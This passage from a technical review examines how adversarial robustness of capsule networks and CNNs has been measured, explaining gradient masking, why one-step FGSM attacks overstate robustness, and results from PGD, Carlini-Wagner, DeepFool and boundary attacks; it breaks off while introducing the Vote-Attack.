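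The transfer test suggests that the white-box PGD attack overstated CapsFake's robustness. Nguyen and colleagues computed PGD images on the five rival detectors and fed them to CapsFake. The images from UnivConv2B lowered its recall to 91.78%, so it missed about 44 of the 535 fakes. Under the white-box PGD attack, it missed only 17, a recall of 96.82%. A white-box attacker can also use images computed on another network, so CapsFake's recall against such an attacker with this budget is at most 91.78%.

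## What accuracy under a one-step attack can show

CapsFake's PGD figure can be correct even though its recall was lower on adversarial images that Nguyen and colleagues had computed using another detector. Each figure gives the share of images still classified correctly after one particular attack, while robustness depends on every change within the budget, including those no attack has tried. FGSM tries only one change per image, so its figures can be very far from the worst case.

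### Two upper bounds

Fix a budget, and let $R$ be the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted change. Let $A$ be the share that it still classifies correctly after some attack. Every image that counts towards $R$ also counts towards $A$, so

$$A = R + O , \qquad O \ge 0 ,$$

where $O$ is the share of images for which a damaging change exists but the attack missed it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define the same gap in terms of the loss and call it the network's obscurity to the attack. They contrast it with ordinary test error. An error rate measured on a sample of unaltered images may come out too high or too low, and a larger sample brings it closer to the truth. A weak attack always errs in the network's favour, and more test images do nothing to correct that.

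For two networks under the same attack, subtraction gives

$$A_{\text{caps}} - A_{\text{CNN}} = (R_{\text{caps}} - R_{\text{CNN}}) + (O_{\text{caps}} - O_{\text{CNN}}) .$$

Suppose FGSM leaves a capsule network with 60% accuracy and a CNN with 20%. If FGSM missed more of the capsule network's errors, the CNN could still be more robust, with a true robust accuracy of 15% against the capsule network's 5%. Running the same attack on both networks is fair only if it misses equally many errors on both. However, if the CNN's measured accuracy is zero, its true robust accuracy is also zero, so the capsule network can't be less robust at that perturbation budget, though it may be just as bad.

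Stronger attacks have reversed the ranking of two defences before. PixelDefend, which cleans up each image before the network classifies it, kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its original evaluation, with a budget of eight brightness steps. An adversarially trained network kept 47%. Uesato and colleagues then used an attack that, instead of using gradients, tries many small random changes and estimates from the outputs which way to move. PixelDefend's accuracy fell below 10%, while the upper bound on the other network's accuracy stayed at 47%. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked the same two defences with other methods and measured 9% and 47%.

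### A step that jumps over the error

FGSM can miss an error even when the gradient points the right way. Define the classification margin as the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so that a negative margin means a misclassification. (This margin is a different quantity from the margin loss used in training.) Let $x$ be the distance the attacker has moved the image along some direction, and let the margin be

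$$m(x) = 0.4 - 2x + 2x^2 .$$

The attack starts at $x = 0$ with a budget of 1. The slope there is $-2$, so increasing $x` lowers the margin, and FGSM uses the whole budget in one step to reach $x = 1$. The margin there is $0.4 - 2 + 2 = 0.4$, the same as at the start, so the network still classifies the image correctly. An iterated attack with steps of 0.25 reaches $x = 0.25$, where the margin is 0.025, and then $x = 0.5$, where it is $-0.1$. The network misclassifies the image at that point, after the attack has used only half the budget.

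The margin is negative for every $x$ between about 0.28 and 0.72. Different budgets therefore give quite different impressions of the same image:

| Budget | Margin after FGSM | Lowest margin within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | −0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

FGSM succeeds on this image with a budget of 0.5 but fails with 1.0. If many test images behave the same way, measured accuracy rises as the budget grows. True robust accuracy can't rise, because the larger budget still allows every change the smaller one does. The next section covers tests of trained networks, some of which show such a rise in measured accuracy.

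A second network has the same starting margin but no curvature, $m(x) = 0.4 - 0.5x$. An attacker needs a change of 0.8 to fool it, almost three times the 0.28 that suffices for the curved network. With a budget of 0.5, FGSM ranks the two correctly, because it fools the curved network but leaves the straight one with a margin of 0.15. With a budget of 1, FGSM fools only the straight network, so the curved one wrongly appears more robust.

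Whether this happened in the capsule experiments depends on how sharply the networks' outputs bend between the original image and its FGSM version. Dynamic routing gives capsule networks many places where a bend could arise, because it multiplies votes by weights that depend on the votes, passes the result through the squashing function, and does this three times. The line-tracing experiments on FGSM showed that CNN outputs bend too, however, and Hinton and colleagues did not report how the loss changed along the step for either of their networks. Measuring it would have taken little compute. An evaluator can compute the gradient once, try ten or twenty step lengths up to the full budget, and keep the most damaging one, which would immediately find the error in the example.

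### The loss that the attacker raises

An attack needs a loss with a usable gradient, but raising that loss does not always cause an error. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives a three-class example in which the permitted change with the highest loss leaves the answer correct. This can happen with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If the correct class has probability 0.40 and the others have 0.30 each, the loss is 0.92 and the answer is correct. If the correct class has 0.45 and the others have 0.50 and 0.05, the answer is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80, so an attack that only maximizes the loss would favor the first case.

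The margin loss of the 2017 capsule network is more prone to this problem because it adds up a separate penalty for each class. If the correct capsule has length 0.9 and all nine others have length 0.6, the loss is $9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5^2 = 1.125$, and the network still answers correctly. If the correct capsule has length 0.5, one wrong capsule has length 0.6 and the rest have length at most 0.1, the answer is wrong, but the loss is only $0.4^2 + 0.5\times 0.5^2 = 0.285$. An attacker who maximises the margin loss may therefore use the perturbation budget to make every wrong capsule a little longer, although an error requires only one to become longer than the correct capsule.

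Worse, the loss can be exactly zero, as in the routing example. Sabour and colleagues' thresholds of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to summed votes of length 3 and 1/3, since squashing turns a sum of length $s$ into an output of length $s^2/(1+s^2)$. When the correct capsule's sum is longer than 3 and every other sum is shorter than 1/3, the gradient is zero and FGSM returns the original image. If 30% of the test images meet these conditions, measured accuracy can't fall below 30% at any budget.

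BIM gets stuck in the same flat region, while PGD's random start may move the image out of it. The logarithmic loss that Gu and colleagues use avoids the problem.

Including the decoder's reconstruction error in the attacked loss does not help the attack much. The error's gradient is generally nonzero, so checking for zero gradients would not reveal the problem. But where the rest of the loss is flat, this is the only gradient left, and FGSM takes a full-sized step along it despite its weight of 0.0005. The step moves the input in a direction that makes the reconstructed digit match it less well, which does not necessarily change the predicted class.

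Flat losses can also make CNNs look more robust than they are. *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a 2025 study, counted zero gradients in networks that tell filled ovals from empty ones on scanned ballots. For a ResNet-20 trained on plain marks, the first PGD gradient was exactly zero on all 1,000 plain test images. According to the study, the network was so confident that the computer rounded its two probabilities to exactly 1 and 0. The gradient of cross-entropy is proportional to the difference between the predicted and correct probabilities, so it was zero. A loss based on the raw scores solved the problem. In a capsule network with margin loss, the flatness comes from the loss formula, so greater numerical precision would not remove it.

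### Small gradients

Squashing also shrinks gradients without removing them. The slope of the output length with respect to the length of the summed vote is

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\frac{s^2}{1+s^2} = \frac{2s}{(1+s^2)^2} .$$

This factor is 0.5 at $s = 1$, 0.06 at $s = 3$, and about 0.002 at $s = 10$, so a confident capsule at $s = 10$ passes back a gradient about 250 times smaller than an undecided one at $s = 1$. Stacking capsule layers multiplies these factors. *Vanishing Activations* (Everett, Zhong and Leontidis, 2023) links the poor scaling of deep capsule networks to vanishing gradients, in the original design and a range of others.

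FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient $g$, so small gradients alone do not stop it. Multiplying $g$ by any positive number $c$ leaves those signs unchanged, so dividing the whole gradient by 250 produces the same attacked image. An attack that takes steps proportional to the gradient would barely change the image.

That argument covers only a factor common to the whole gradient, but squashing applies a different factor to each class. Take a toy network with one pixel, where the correct capsule has a summed vote of length 10 and its rival one of length 1, so the outputs are 0.99 and 0.50. Brightening the pixel by the full budget would shorten the correct sum by 8 and the rival's by 0.1, and darkening it would lengthen them by the same amounts. An attacker who wants to close the gap between the outputs should brighten the pixel, which changes the outputs to 0.80 and 0.45 and shrinks the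 gap from 0.49 to 0.35. But FGSM relies on the slopes at the starting point, which are 0.002 for the correct capsule and 0.5 for the rival, and these are inaccurate over the full step. They predict that brightening would lower the correct output by $0.002\times 8 = 0.016$ and the rival's by $0.5\times 0.1 = 0.05$, which would widen the gap. FGSM therefore darkens the pixel, and the gap shrinks only to 0.45.

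A network can also keep high accuracy under a one-step attack because of rounding. Its gradient can become so small that rounding errors determine the signs, or that the computer stores it as zero. In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained a three-layer network with a penalty that pushed its neurons onto the flat ends of their response curves. Its accuracy was 97.2% on clean images and 96.6% under FGSM. More than 98% of the gradient's components were exactly zero, and for 97.9% of the images all of them were, so FGSM left those images unchanged. When Brendel and Bethge computed the gradient on a copy of the network with slightly gentler response curves and tested the original on the resulting images, accuracy fell to 1.7%. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial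 Attacks* (2025) studies rounding errors in gradients under cross-entropy and describes a loss designed to reduce them.

### Signs of gradient masking

Zero gradients, rounding errors and misleading directions are all forms of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily produces this effect. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The matrix capsule paper appeared at the same conference but was not among the nine.

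Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs. Each describes a result that should be impossible if the attacks are doing their job:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one. Small steps can reach everything that one large step can, so the iterated attack has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more and can copy anything the other does.
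- An attack without any limit on the change still fails on some images. It could simply replace the picture with one of another class.
- Random sampling of 100,000 or more points within the budget finds errors that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A larger budget does not produce more errors.

The signs may not appear in every case, and they can also appear because an attack is badly configured, as with the oversized PGD steps in the CapsFake experiment.

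Later guidance from Carlini and colleagues adds more demanding tests. They advise against using FGSM as the only attack, since its inventors designed it to show that networks behave almost linearly, not as a strong attack. They also consider ready-made attacks with default settings insufficient for a new kind of network, because researchers tuned those settings on older kinds. They recommend doubling the number of iterations to confirm that the attack gains nothing, trying attacks that don't use gradients, and plotting accuracy as the perturbation budget increases until accuracy reaches zero. When evaluators use several attacks, they should count an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. For example, if one attack fools the network on images 1 to 5 out of ten and another on images 4 to 8, accuracy is 50% under each attack, but the evaluators should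 report 20% because the network withstands both attacks on only two images.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) emphasises fitting the attack to the defence. For most of the thirteen defences it examines, the paper builds a loss on which gradient descent can succeed, chooses a way to minimise it, and repeats the process with the lessons from earlier attempts. For capsule networks, this means at least replacing the margin loss in the attack.

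A simple way to test whether a gradient is useful to an attack is to replace it with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress an image before classifying it, did this with one such defence. The attack worked about as well as before, which the study took as evidence that the gradient had carried little useful information. The equivalent test for FGSM would replace the gradient's signs with random ones. For a linear classifier with 1,024 pixels and weights of equal size, FGSM moves the score by 1,024 units, while random signs mostly cancel and typically move it by about $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. An FGSM attack that does no better than random signs has therefore lost a very large advantage.

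In the most recent guidance, *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) question the use of a single budget, because the accuracy curves of two networks can cross and their ranking then depends on the budget chosen. When they tested this with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, changing the budget moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the ranking under the $L_2$ measure. They recommend running a pool of attacks that search for the smallest damaging change to each image, keeping the smallest found by any attack, and drawing the whole curve from these distances. A curve built this way can never rise with the budget, because an image that fails at 0.5 also counts as failed at 1. It is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, but adding attacks to the pool can only tighten it.

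None of this is a definitive test. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, still finds no single procedure that detects gradient masking across the main types of system.

### What the 2018 checks exclude

Hinton and colleagues checked their network for the failure that Brendel and Bethge had found. Their matrix capsules use neither squashing nor the margin loss, so the calculations above don't carry over directly. But the spread loss also has a flat region, and each capsule's activation can flatten out too, because it comes from a logistic function. The slope of that function at output $a$ is proportional to $a(1-a)$, which is about 0.001 when $a$ is 0.999.

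The capsule gradients were two orders of magnitude smaller than the CNN's, but this is harmless for FGSM. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent numbers down to about $10^{-38}$ with full relative precision, so a further factor of 100 makes no difference unless the gradient was already close to that limit. The check on gradient size does rule out a collapse like the one in Brendel and Bethge's network.

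The capsule gradients contained a smaller percentage of zeros than the CNN's, but the paper gives neither percentage and doesn't report how the zeros were distributed across images. The distribution matters because FGSM can't change an image whose gradient is all zeros. For example, among 100 images, the capsule network could have all-zero gradients for 15 and no zeros for the other 85, which makes 15% zeros in total. If a fifth of the pixels in every image had a zero gradient on the CNN, its total would be 20%. The capsule network would have fewer zeros, yet FGSM couldn't change 15 of its images, while on the CNN it could still change four fifths of the pixels in every image. A flat loss is therefore unlikely to explain the whole capsule advantage, but it could account for part of the accuracy that remained at large budgets. Counting the images with an all-zero gradient would have settled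 this.

Neither check tests the gradient's direction. In the worked example, the gradient at the start is $-2$, which is neither zero nor small, but FGSM with a budget of 1 still fails.

The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) could have exposed that kind of failure, so the capsule network's lead under BIM is better evidence than its lead under FGSM. How much better depends on the attack settings, which the paper doesn't report. In the example, ten steps of 0.01 move the image only to $x = 0.1$, where the margin is still 0.22, and one step of 1 fails in the same way as FGSM. The paper also doesn't state whether BIM lowered the capsule network's accuracy further than FGSM did, which we would need to know to check for the first warning sign. The transfer test would help check for the second, but the paper gives no figures for it. Hinton and colleagues report no random sampling.

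The capsule network's accuracy under untargeted FGSM never dropped below 20%, the level of guessing. Carlini and colleagues expect every network to fall at least that far under a large budget. An attacker who may change each pixel by half the brightness range can turn all images into the same plain grey, so the network gives the same answer every time. With five equally common classes, that answer is right for a fifth of the images. An attacker with a useful gradient does better than this by causing wrong answers, so accuracy should fall below 20%, as the CNN's did.

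The capsule network's accuracy floor has three possible explanations. FGSM's steps may have acted much like noise, obscuring the toy without pushing the network towards a specific mistake. The attack may have fooled the network on most images and failed on the rest. Or the network may have withstood every permitted change on some images, which is possible because the budgets were not extreme. The paper's sample images go up to an epsilon of 0.4 in units of each image's own standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, the permitted change is 0.08, about a sixth of what it takes to reach plain grey. The noise explanation fits best, because noise would be expected to lower accuracy to the level of guessing and no further, while real robustness would have no particular reason to leave it there. Confirming this would have required a test at the same budgets with the sign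 of each pixel's change chosen at random.

### Accuracy, size and pixel scale

Even under a perfect attack, two networks may differ in ways unrelated to capsules, most obviously in clean accuracy. In the 2018 comparison, clean accuracy differed by 3.4 percentage points, too little to explain a large gap under attack directly. When the difference is greater, the choice of measure can determine which network appears more robust. For example, if network A has 90% accuracy on clean images and 45% under attack, and network B has 75% and 42%, A has the higher robust accuracy. But the attack succeeded on half of the images that A had classified correctly and only 44% of B's, so B is more robust by success rate. Success rate, the measure that Hahn and colleagues used, adjusts for the difference in clean accuracy but has its own bias, because the images that a weaker network classifies correctly tend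 to be the easy ones, which may also be harder to attack.

The capsule networks and CNNs differed in size. The 2018 capsule network had less than a tenth of the CNN's parameters, while the dynamic routing network in Hahn and colleagues' experiment had about 19 times as many as the original ResNet-20. The capsule network did better in both comparisons, so a tendency for larger networks to resist FGSM better can't explain both results. The difference in size could still have distorted either comparison.

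The size of the perturbation that a given epsilon allows depends on the pixel scale. An epsilon of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but about 13 if they run from −1 to 1. If two networks receive differently scaled inputs, the same epsilon therefore allows a larger change to one network's images than to the other's. This may change which network is more accurate, because their ranking under FGSM can flip with the size of the perturbation. Hinton and colleagues avoided this problem by preparing the images identically for both networks.

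Gu and colleagues compared two networks with nearly equal clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 at 92.18% and a capsule network on the same base at 92.80%. The capsule network had many more parameters in its final layers. The matrices that turn its 1,024 primary capsules of eight numbers into votes for ten capsules of 16 numbers added about 1.3 million, while an ordinary final layer working on 512 averaged features would have about 5,000. The capsule network kept the higher accuracy under every attack they ran, but Gu and colleagues did not call it more robust, both because of this difference in parameters and because a stronger attack might lower its accuracy further.

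## Tests with iterated and minimum-distance attacks

Two studies ran stronger standard attacks on capsule networks trained in the ordinary way. *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Michels, Uelwer and colleagues, 2019) measured how large a change each attack needed to cause an error. *Increasing the adversarial robustness and explainability of capsule networks with γ-capsules* (Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez, 2018) compared FGSM with PGD at fixed budgets. At medium and large budgets, PGD removed nearly all the accuracy that FGSM had left. The distance measurements from the 2019 study are harder to interpret because the ranking of capsule and convolutional networks changes with the attack.

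### From a fixed budget to a distance

Let $d(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify image $x$, and set it to zero if the network already gets $x$ wrong. Robust accuracy $R(\epsilon)$ is then the share of images with $d(x) > \epsilon$. The distances therefore determine the whole accuracy curve, and their mean is the area under it:

$$\text{mean distance} = \int_0^\infty R(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon .$$

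A network with a larger mean distance can still be less accurate at a given attack budget. Suppose network A has distances of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.0 on four images, and network B has 0.6 on all four. A has the larger mean, 0.9 against 0.6, but with a budget of 0.5, A's accuracy is 25% and B's is 100%. With a budget of 1, A's accuracy is still 25% and B's is 0%. B has the larger median, 0.6 against 0.2.

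An attack may find a change that fools the network but is not the smallest one that would, so a weak attack overstates the minimum distance just as it overstates accuracy. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks and scored each against the smallest change that any of them found for each image. An attack that always matched this smallest change would score 100%. On five CIFAR-10 networks, under the $L_\infty$ measure, FGSM scored 62.9%, even though it could search for the smallest budget that worked on each image, and the best version of the Basic Iterative Method scored 94.6%. Under the $L_2$ measure, the leading attacks reached 92.9%, while two versions of DeepFool scored 40.6% and 32.3%, among the worst results.

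None of the five models was a capsule network, so the scores may not carry over to capsule networks. Scionis and colleagues point out that an attack can come close to the smallest known distances on one network and stay far from them on another. This is the main difficulty in comparing capsule networks with CNNs by distance.

### Four attacks at equal clean accuracy

Michels and colleagues trained a CNN and a capsule network on each of MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and matched their clean accuracy closely. Both networks reached 99.4% on MNIST and 88.2% on CIFAR-10. On SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, both scored around 92.5%, differing by at most 0.25 percentage points. Differences in clean accuracy therefore can't explain the results.

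All the capsule networks used dynamic routing, the margin loss and a decoder. The MNIST network was a smaller version of the original CapsNet. For CIFAR-10, the researchers adapted a design with three convolutional capsule layers and added a "none of the above" category, to which lower capsules can send votes that fit no class.

They ran a Carlini-Wagner attack aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, DeepFool, the boundary attack and a universal attack. The boundary attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2017, starts from random noise that the network misclassifies and takes a random walk towards the original image, accepting only steps that keep the answer wrong. Because it uses only the predicted label, misleading gradients cannot affect it. The universal attack looks for a single perturbation that works on many images. It computes an FGSM perturbation for every image in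 a batch, adds the average of these to the common perturbation, and repeats until accuracy falls below 50%.

The table gives the average $L_2$ size of the changes, with the CNN first and the capsule network second:

| Data set | Carlini-Wagner (targeted) | Boundary (no gradients) | DeepFool | Universal (built on FGSM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 / 1.82 | 3.07 / 3.26 | 1.07 / 2.02 | 6.71 / 11.45 |
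| Fashion-MNIST | 0.51 / 0.50 | 1.24 / 0.93 | 0.31 / 0.55 | 2.61 / 5.31 |
| SVHN | 0.67 / 0.60 | 2.42 / 1.88 | 0.41 / 0.80 | 2.46 / 8.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 1.38 / 0.72 | 0.23 / 0.16 | 2.45 / 2.70 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack needed smaller changes on the capsule network for three of the four data sets. The difference on Fashion-MNIST is too small to be meaningful, but on CIFAR-10 the change was 38% smaller. Its $L_2$ distance was 0.23, which is only about one brightness step per colour value if spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values. The boundary attack also needed smaller changes on the capsule networks for the same three data sets, by larger margins. DeepFool needed larger changes on the capsule networks for three of the four data sets, nearly twice as large as on the convolutional networks, and the universal attack needed larger changes on the capsule networks for all four.

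The three image-by-image attacks agree only in the first and last rows. All three needed larger changes for the capsule network than for the convolutional network on MNIST, and smaller ones on CIFAR-10. Averaging over data sets would obscure this difference. The MNIST result may be a real advantage for capsules on the task they were first designed for, though it is only 6% under the boundary attack.

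Carlini and colleagues warn against this kind of attack-by-attack verdict, where one network wins under one attack and the other under another. They recommend taking the smallest change that any attack finds for each image. Michels and colleagues published only averages, but the lowest average for each network and data set gives a rough upper bound on the mean of these smallest changes. For the CNNs the bounds are 1.07, 0.31, 0.41 and 0.23, all from DeepFool. For the capsule networks they are 1.82, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.16, the first three from Carlini-Wagner. Taken at face value, these bounds put the capsule networks ahead on three of the four data sets.

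However, those three capsule figures come from an attack with a harder task. It had to reach a random target class, which is usually not the easiest wrong class to reach, and the target had to win by a set margin. On the CNNs, the targeted Carlini-Wagner changes were 31% to 65% larger than the untargeted DeepFool changes, about as one would expect. If dropping the target reduced the changes on the capsule networks by the same proportion, the first three bounds would fall to roughly 1.4, 0.30 and 0.37. Capsules would then stay ahead on MNIST and be level or slightly behind on the other datasets. This is only an extrapolation, and an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack would have settled the question.

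Michels and colleagues concluded that capsule networks are not generally more robust than convolutional networks and that it is hard to say which kind is more vulnerable. The results in the table don't show that either kind is generally more robust.

The averages also rest on small samples, with 1,000 images for DeepFool and the boundary attack and 500 for Carlini-Wagner, and no measure of spread is given. The CNNs were simple baselines. Athalye and colleagues trained a standard wide ResNet to 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, nearly seven points above either network here. The boundary attack had probably not finished its search. Its changes were 1.8 to 3.7 times as large as those of the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, whereas Carlini and colleagues report that the boundary attack often rivals the best white-box attacks when it gets enough queries.

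Gu and Tresp reported a capsule advantage under the Carlini-Wagner attack, using the default settings of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Cinà and colleagues found that the library's implementations rarely ranked near the top. One attack that scored 90.9% in its original code scored about 26% in the library's version, mainly because a different default number of restarts used up the permitted computation. Weak settings could therefore explain some of the disagreement.

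### Does the pattern fit gradient masking?

On the capsule networks, the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack found smaller average changes than DeepFool, an untargeted attack, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so if DeepFool had come close to the smallest possible changes, no targeted attack could have found much smaller ones. The two attacks used different random samples of images, but the targeted attack never found smaller average changes than DeepFool on the CNNs. DeepFool evidently missed smaller changes on these capsule networks.

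A likely reason lies in the scores that each attack used. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, Michels and colleagues converted a capsule's output length $F$ into

$$Z = \operatorname{arctanh}(2F-1) = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{F}{1-F} .$$

Squashing turns a summed vote of length $s$ into $F = s^2/(1+s^2)$, so $F/(1-F) = s^2$ and $Z = \ln s$. Converting $F$ to $Z$ removes much of the flattening that squashing causes, although $Z$ still grows only with the logarithm of $s$. At $s = 10$, the slope of $Z$ is 0.1, about 50 times the slope of $F$. DeepFool, by contrast, used the squashed outputs directly.

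A two-pixel image illustrates the effect on the attack's direction. Suppose the correct capsule's summed vote has length 3 and its rival's has length 1. Changing the first pixel shortens the correct capsule's sum by the same amount, and changing the second lengthens the rival's by the same amount. The shortest route to a tie changes both pixels by 1, an $L_2$ distance of 1.41. The slopes of the squashed outputs are 0.06 and 0.5, so DeepFool's first direction changes almost entirely the second pixel, and a straight line in that direction reaches the tie only after a distance of 1.80. With the converted scores, the slopes are 1/3 and 1, and the distance is 1.58.

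The softmax at the end of a CNN also saturates, but when two classes compete, it shrinks both gradients by the same factor and so preserves the gradient direction. Squashing changes that direction because it acts on each capsule separately. Recomputing the direction after each step reduces the resulting detour but may not remove it.

This is a mild form of gradient masking, in which the gradient is a poor guide until the attacker changes the scores. The table shows no sign of a more severe form. If the gradients had been useless, the boundary attack should have found smaller changes than the gradient attacks, but it never did. The CIFAR-10 results do not fit the pattern, because DeepFool's changes there were smaller on the capsule network than on the CNN, and smaller than those of any other attack.

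The clearest evidence of masking comes from a transfer test of the universal attack. Michels and colleagues computed changes on one network and applied them to the other. Changes from the Carlini-Wagner attack carried over at most 3.8% of the time, compared with at most 14.1% for DeepFool and 26.1% for the boundary attack. Low rates are unsurprising for changes made as small as possible, since they barely cross the first network's boundary. For a transfer test, Carlini and colleagues recommend images that the first network misclassifies with high confidence.

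Universal changes carried over much better from the CNN to the capsule network, with rates of 38.2% on MNIST, 25.7% on Fashion-MNIST, 53.4% on SVHN and 47.2% on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, changes computed on the CNN, with an average size of 2.46, fooled the capsule network on more than half of the images. The same method needed changes of 8.59 to push accuracy below 50% when it used the capsule network's own gradients. The attack computed on the CNN therefore did as much damage with less than a third of the change, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list.

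The paper's caption labels the figures for universal perturbations as accuracies, while the poster by Michels and colleagues labels them as fooling rates. The poster's label fits the accompanying text better, because the text describes the CNN's smaller perturbations as transferring well. The choice of label makes little difference for SVHN, where the capsule network's accuracy would be about 47% under the poster's label and 53% under the paper's.

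The universal attack's distances are a poor measure of robustness. On MNIST, its distance on the capsule network was 11.45, but Carlini and colleagues note that the median distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit is below 9. An attacker could therefore replace most digits with an image of a different digit with a smaller change.

### The same networks under FGSM and PGD

Peer and colleagues tested both original routing procedures on three data sets, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Their PGD attack took 40 steps of 0.01. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and the three numbers under each attack are for budgets of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5:

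| Data set | Routing | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Dynamic | 99.12 | 79.29 / 26.61 / 28.94 | 55.76 / 0.25 / 0.0 |
| MNIST | EM | 98.58 | 74.91 / 46.59 / 22.67 | 10.49 / 0.09 / 0.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Dynamic | 90.10 | 25.16 / 14.71 / 18.29 | 3.14 / 0.26 / 0.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST | EM | 88.69 | 1.96 / 5.31 / 7.19 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| smallNORB | Dynamic | 89.82 | 35.38 / 7.94 / 2.61 | 20.99 / 0.17 / 0.0 |
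| smallNORB | EM | 83.10 | 28.38 / 15.27 / 14.37 | 7.09 / 0.02 / 0.0 |

With EM routing on smallNORB and a perturbation budget of 0.3, accuracy was 15.27% under FGSM and 0.02% under PGD. True robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.02%, and nearly every image that was still classified correctly under FGSM had an adversarial example within the budget that FGSM did not find.

The Fashion-MNIST results show the same failure of FGSM even without a comparison to PGD. With EM routing, accuracy under FGSM rose from 1.96% to 7.19% as the budget grew from 0.1 to 0.5. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, so at 0.5 it is at most 1.96%. At least 5.23 of the 7.19 points, nearly three quarters, must come from images with adversarial examples that FGSM missed. Its single step had become too long and overshot smaller perturbations that caused misclassification. With dynamic routing, accuracy also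 rose between 0.3 and 0.5 on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

FGSM also distorted the comparison between the two routing procedures. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, EM routing appeared 20 points more robust than dynamic routing. Under PGD, both had accuracy below 0.3%. At a budget of 0.1, where some accuracy remained, dynamic routing did better than EM routing on all three data sets.

Peer and colleagues trained no CNN alongside these networks, so the table can't show which kind is more robust, but it does limit how large a capsule advantage could be. At a budget of 0.3, no capsule network kept more than 0.26% accuracy, so none could beat even a CNN with zero accuracy by more than 0.26 percentage points. The advantage could be larger at a budget of 0.1, particularly on MNIST, where dynamic routing kept 55.76% accuracy, though that figure is only an upper bound.

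The capsule networks that Peer and colleagues tested were much less accurate than the original ones, so they may not represent the original designs well. Hinton and colleagues released no code for EM routing, so Peer and colleagues used a reimplementation from *Avoiding Implementation Pitfalls of "Matrix Capsules with EM Routing" by Hinton* (Gritzman, 2019), which corrected several mistakes common in other versions. For example, when a higher capsule receives votes from only one lower capsule, the spread is zero and the logarithm in the activation formula is undefined. Gritzman's own tests reached 95.4% accuracy on smallNORB, but Peer and colleagues got only 83.10%, which is more than nine times the error rate of the best 2018 network. Their dynamic routing network, which had an added hidden layer of 32 capsules, had almost four times the 2.7% error rate that Sabour and colleagues reported.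 Peer and colleagues shrank the images to 28×28 pixels and did not vary them at random during training, which may explain part of both gaps.

The routing hardly worked as intended either. Peer and colleagues measured how selectively lower capsules distributed their votes, on a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (a single recipient). Dynamic routing scored 0.01 or 0.02, so it was close to plain averaging. EM routing scored around 0.3, but its hidden capsules responded almost identically to images of one class and images of all classes. Capsule networks with better-functioning routing might therefore resist PGD for longer.

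The budgets differ from those of the 2018 experiment. For an image whose brightness has a standard deviation of 0.2, the largest epsilon among the 2018 sample images allows a change of 0.08 per pixel, while the smallest budget that Peer and colleagues used was 0.1. Their PGD results therefore show how EM routing fails at larger budgets, but not how much of the accuracy that Hinton and colleagues measured at smaller budgets would remain under PGD.

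## An attack that bypasses the routing step

In Peer and colleagues' tests, PGD with large budgets removed almost all of the capsule networks' accuracy. With a smaller budget, capsule networks still seemed to have an advantage. Gu and colleagues allowed a change of about eight brightness steps per pixel on CIFAR-10. PGD fooled ResNet-18, an 18-layer CNN, on every test image, but a capsule network built on the same base kept 17.3% accuracy. Gu and colleagues suspected that PGD was failing because its gradient had to pass back through routing, so they designed the "Vote-Attack", which bypasses routing. It cut the capsule network's accuracy to 4.83%.

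### Attacking the output and attacking the votes

Their baseline, Caps-Attack, raises the loss on the network's final output. With the logarithmic class scores described earlier, $Z_j(x) = \log\|\mathbf{v}_j(x)\|$, it looks for the permitted change

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\; L\big(\mathrm{softmax}(Z(x+\delta)),\,y\big) ,$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss.

Vote-Attack keeps this loss but computes the scores differently. With $N$ primary capsules and the squashing function $g$, the score of class $j$ becomes

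$$Z^{\text{vote}}_j(x) = \log\Big\|\,g\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}(x)\Big)\Big\| .$$

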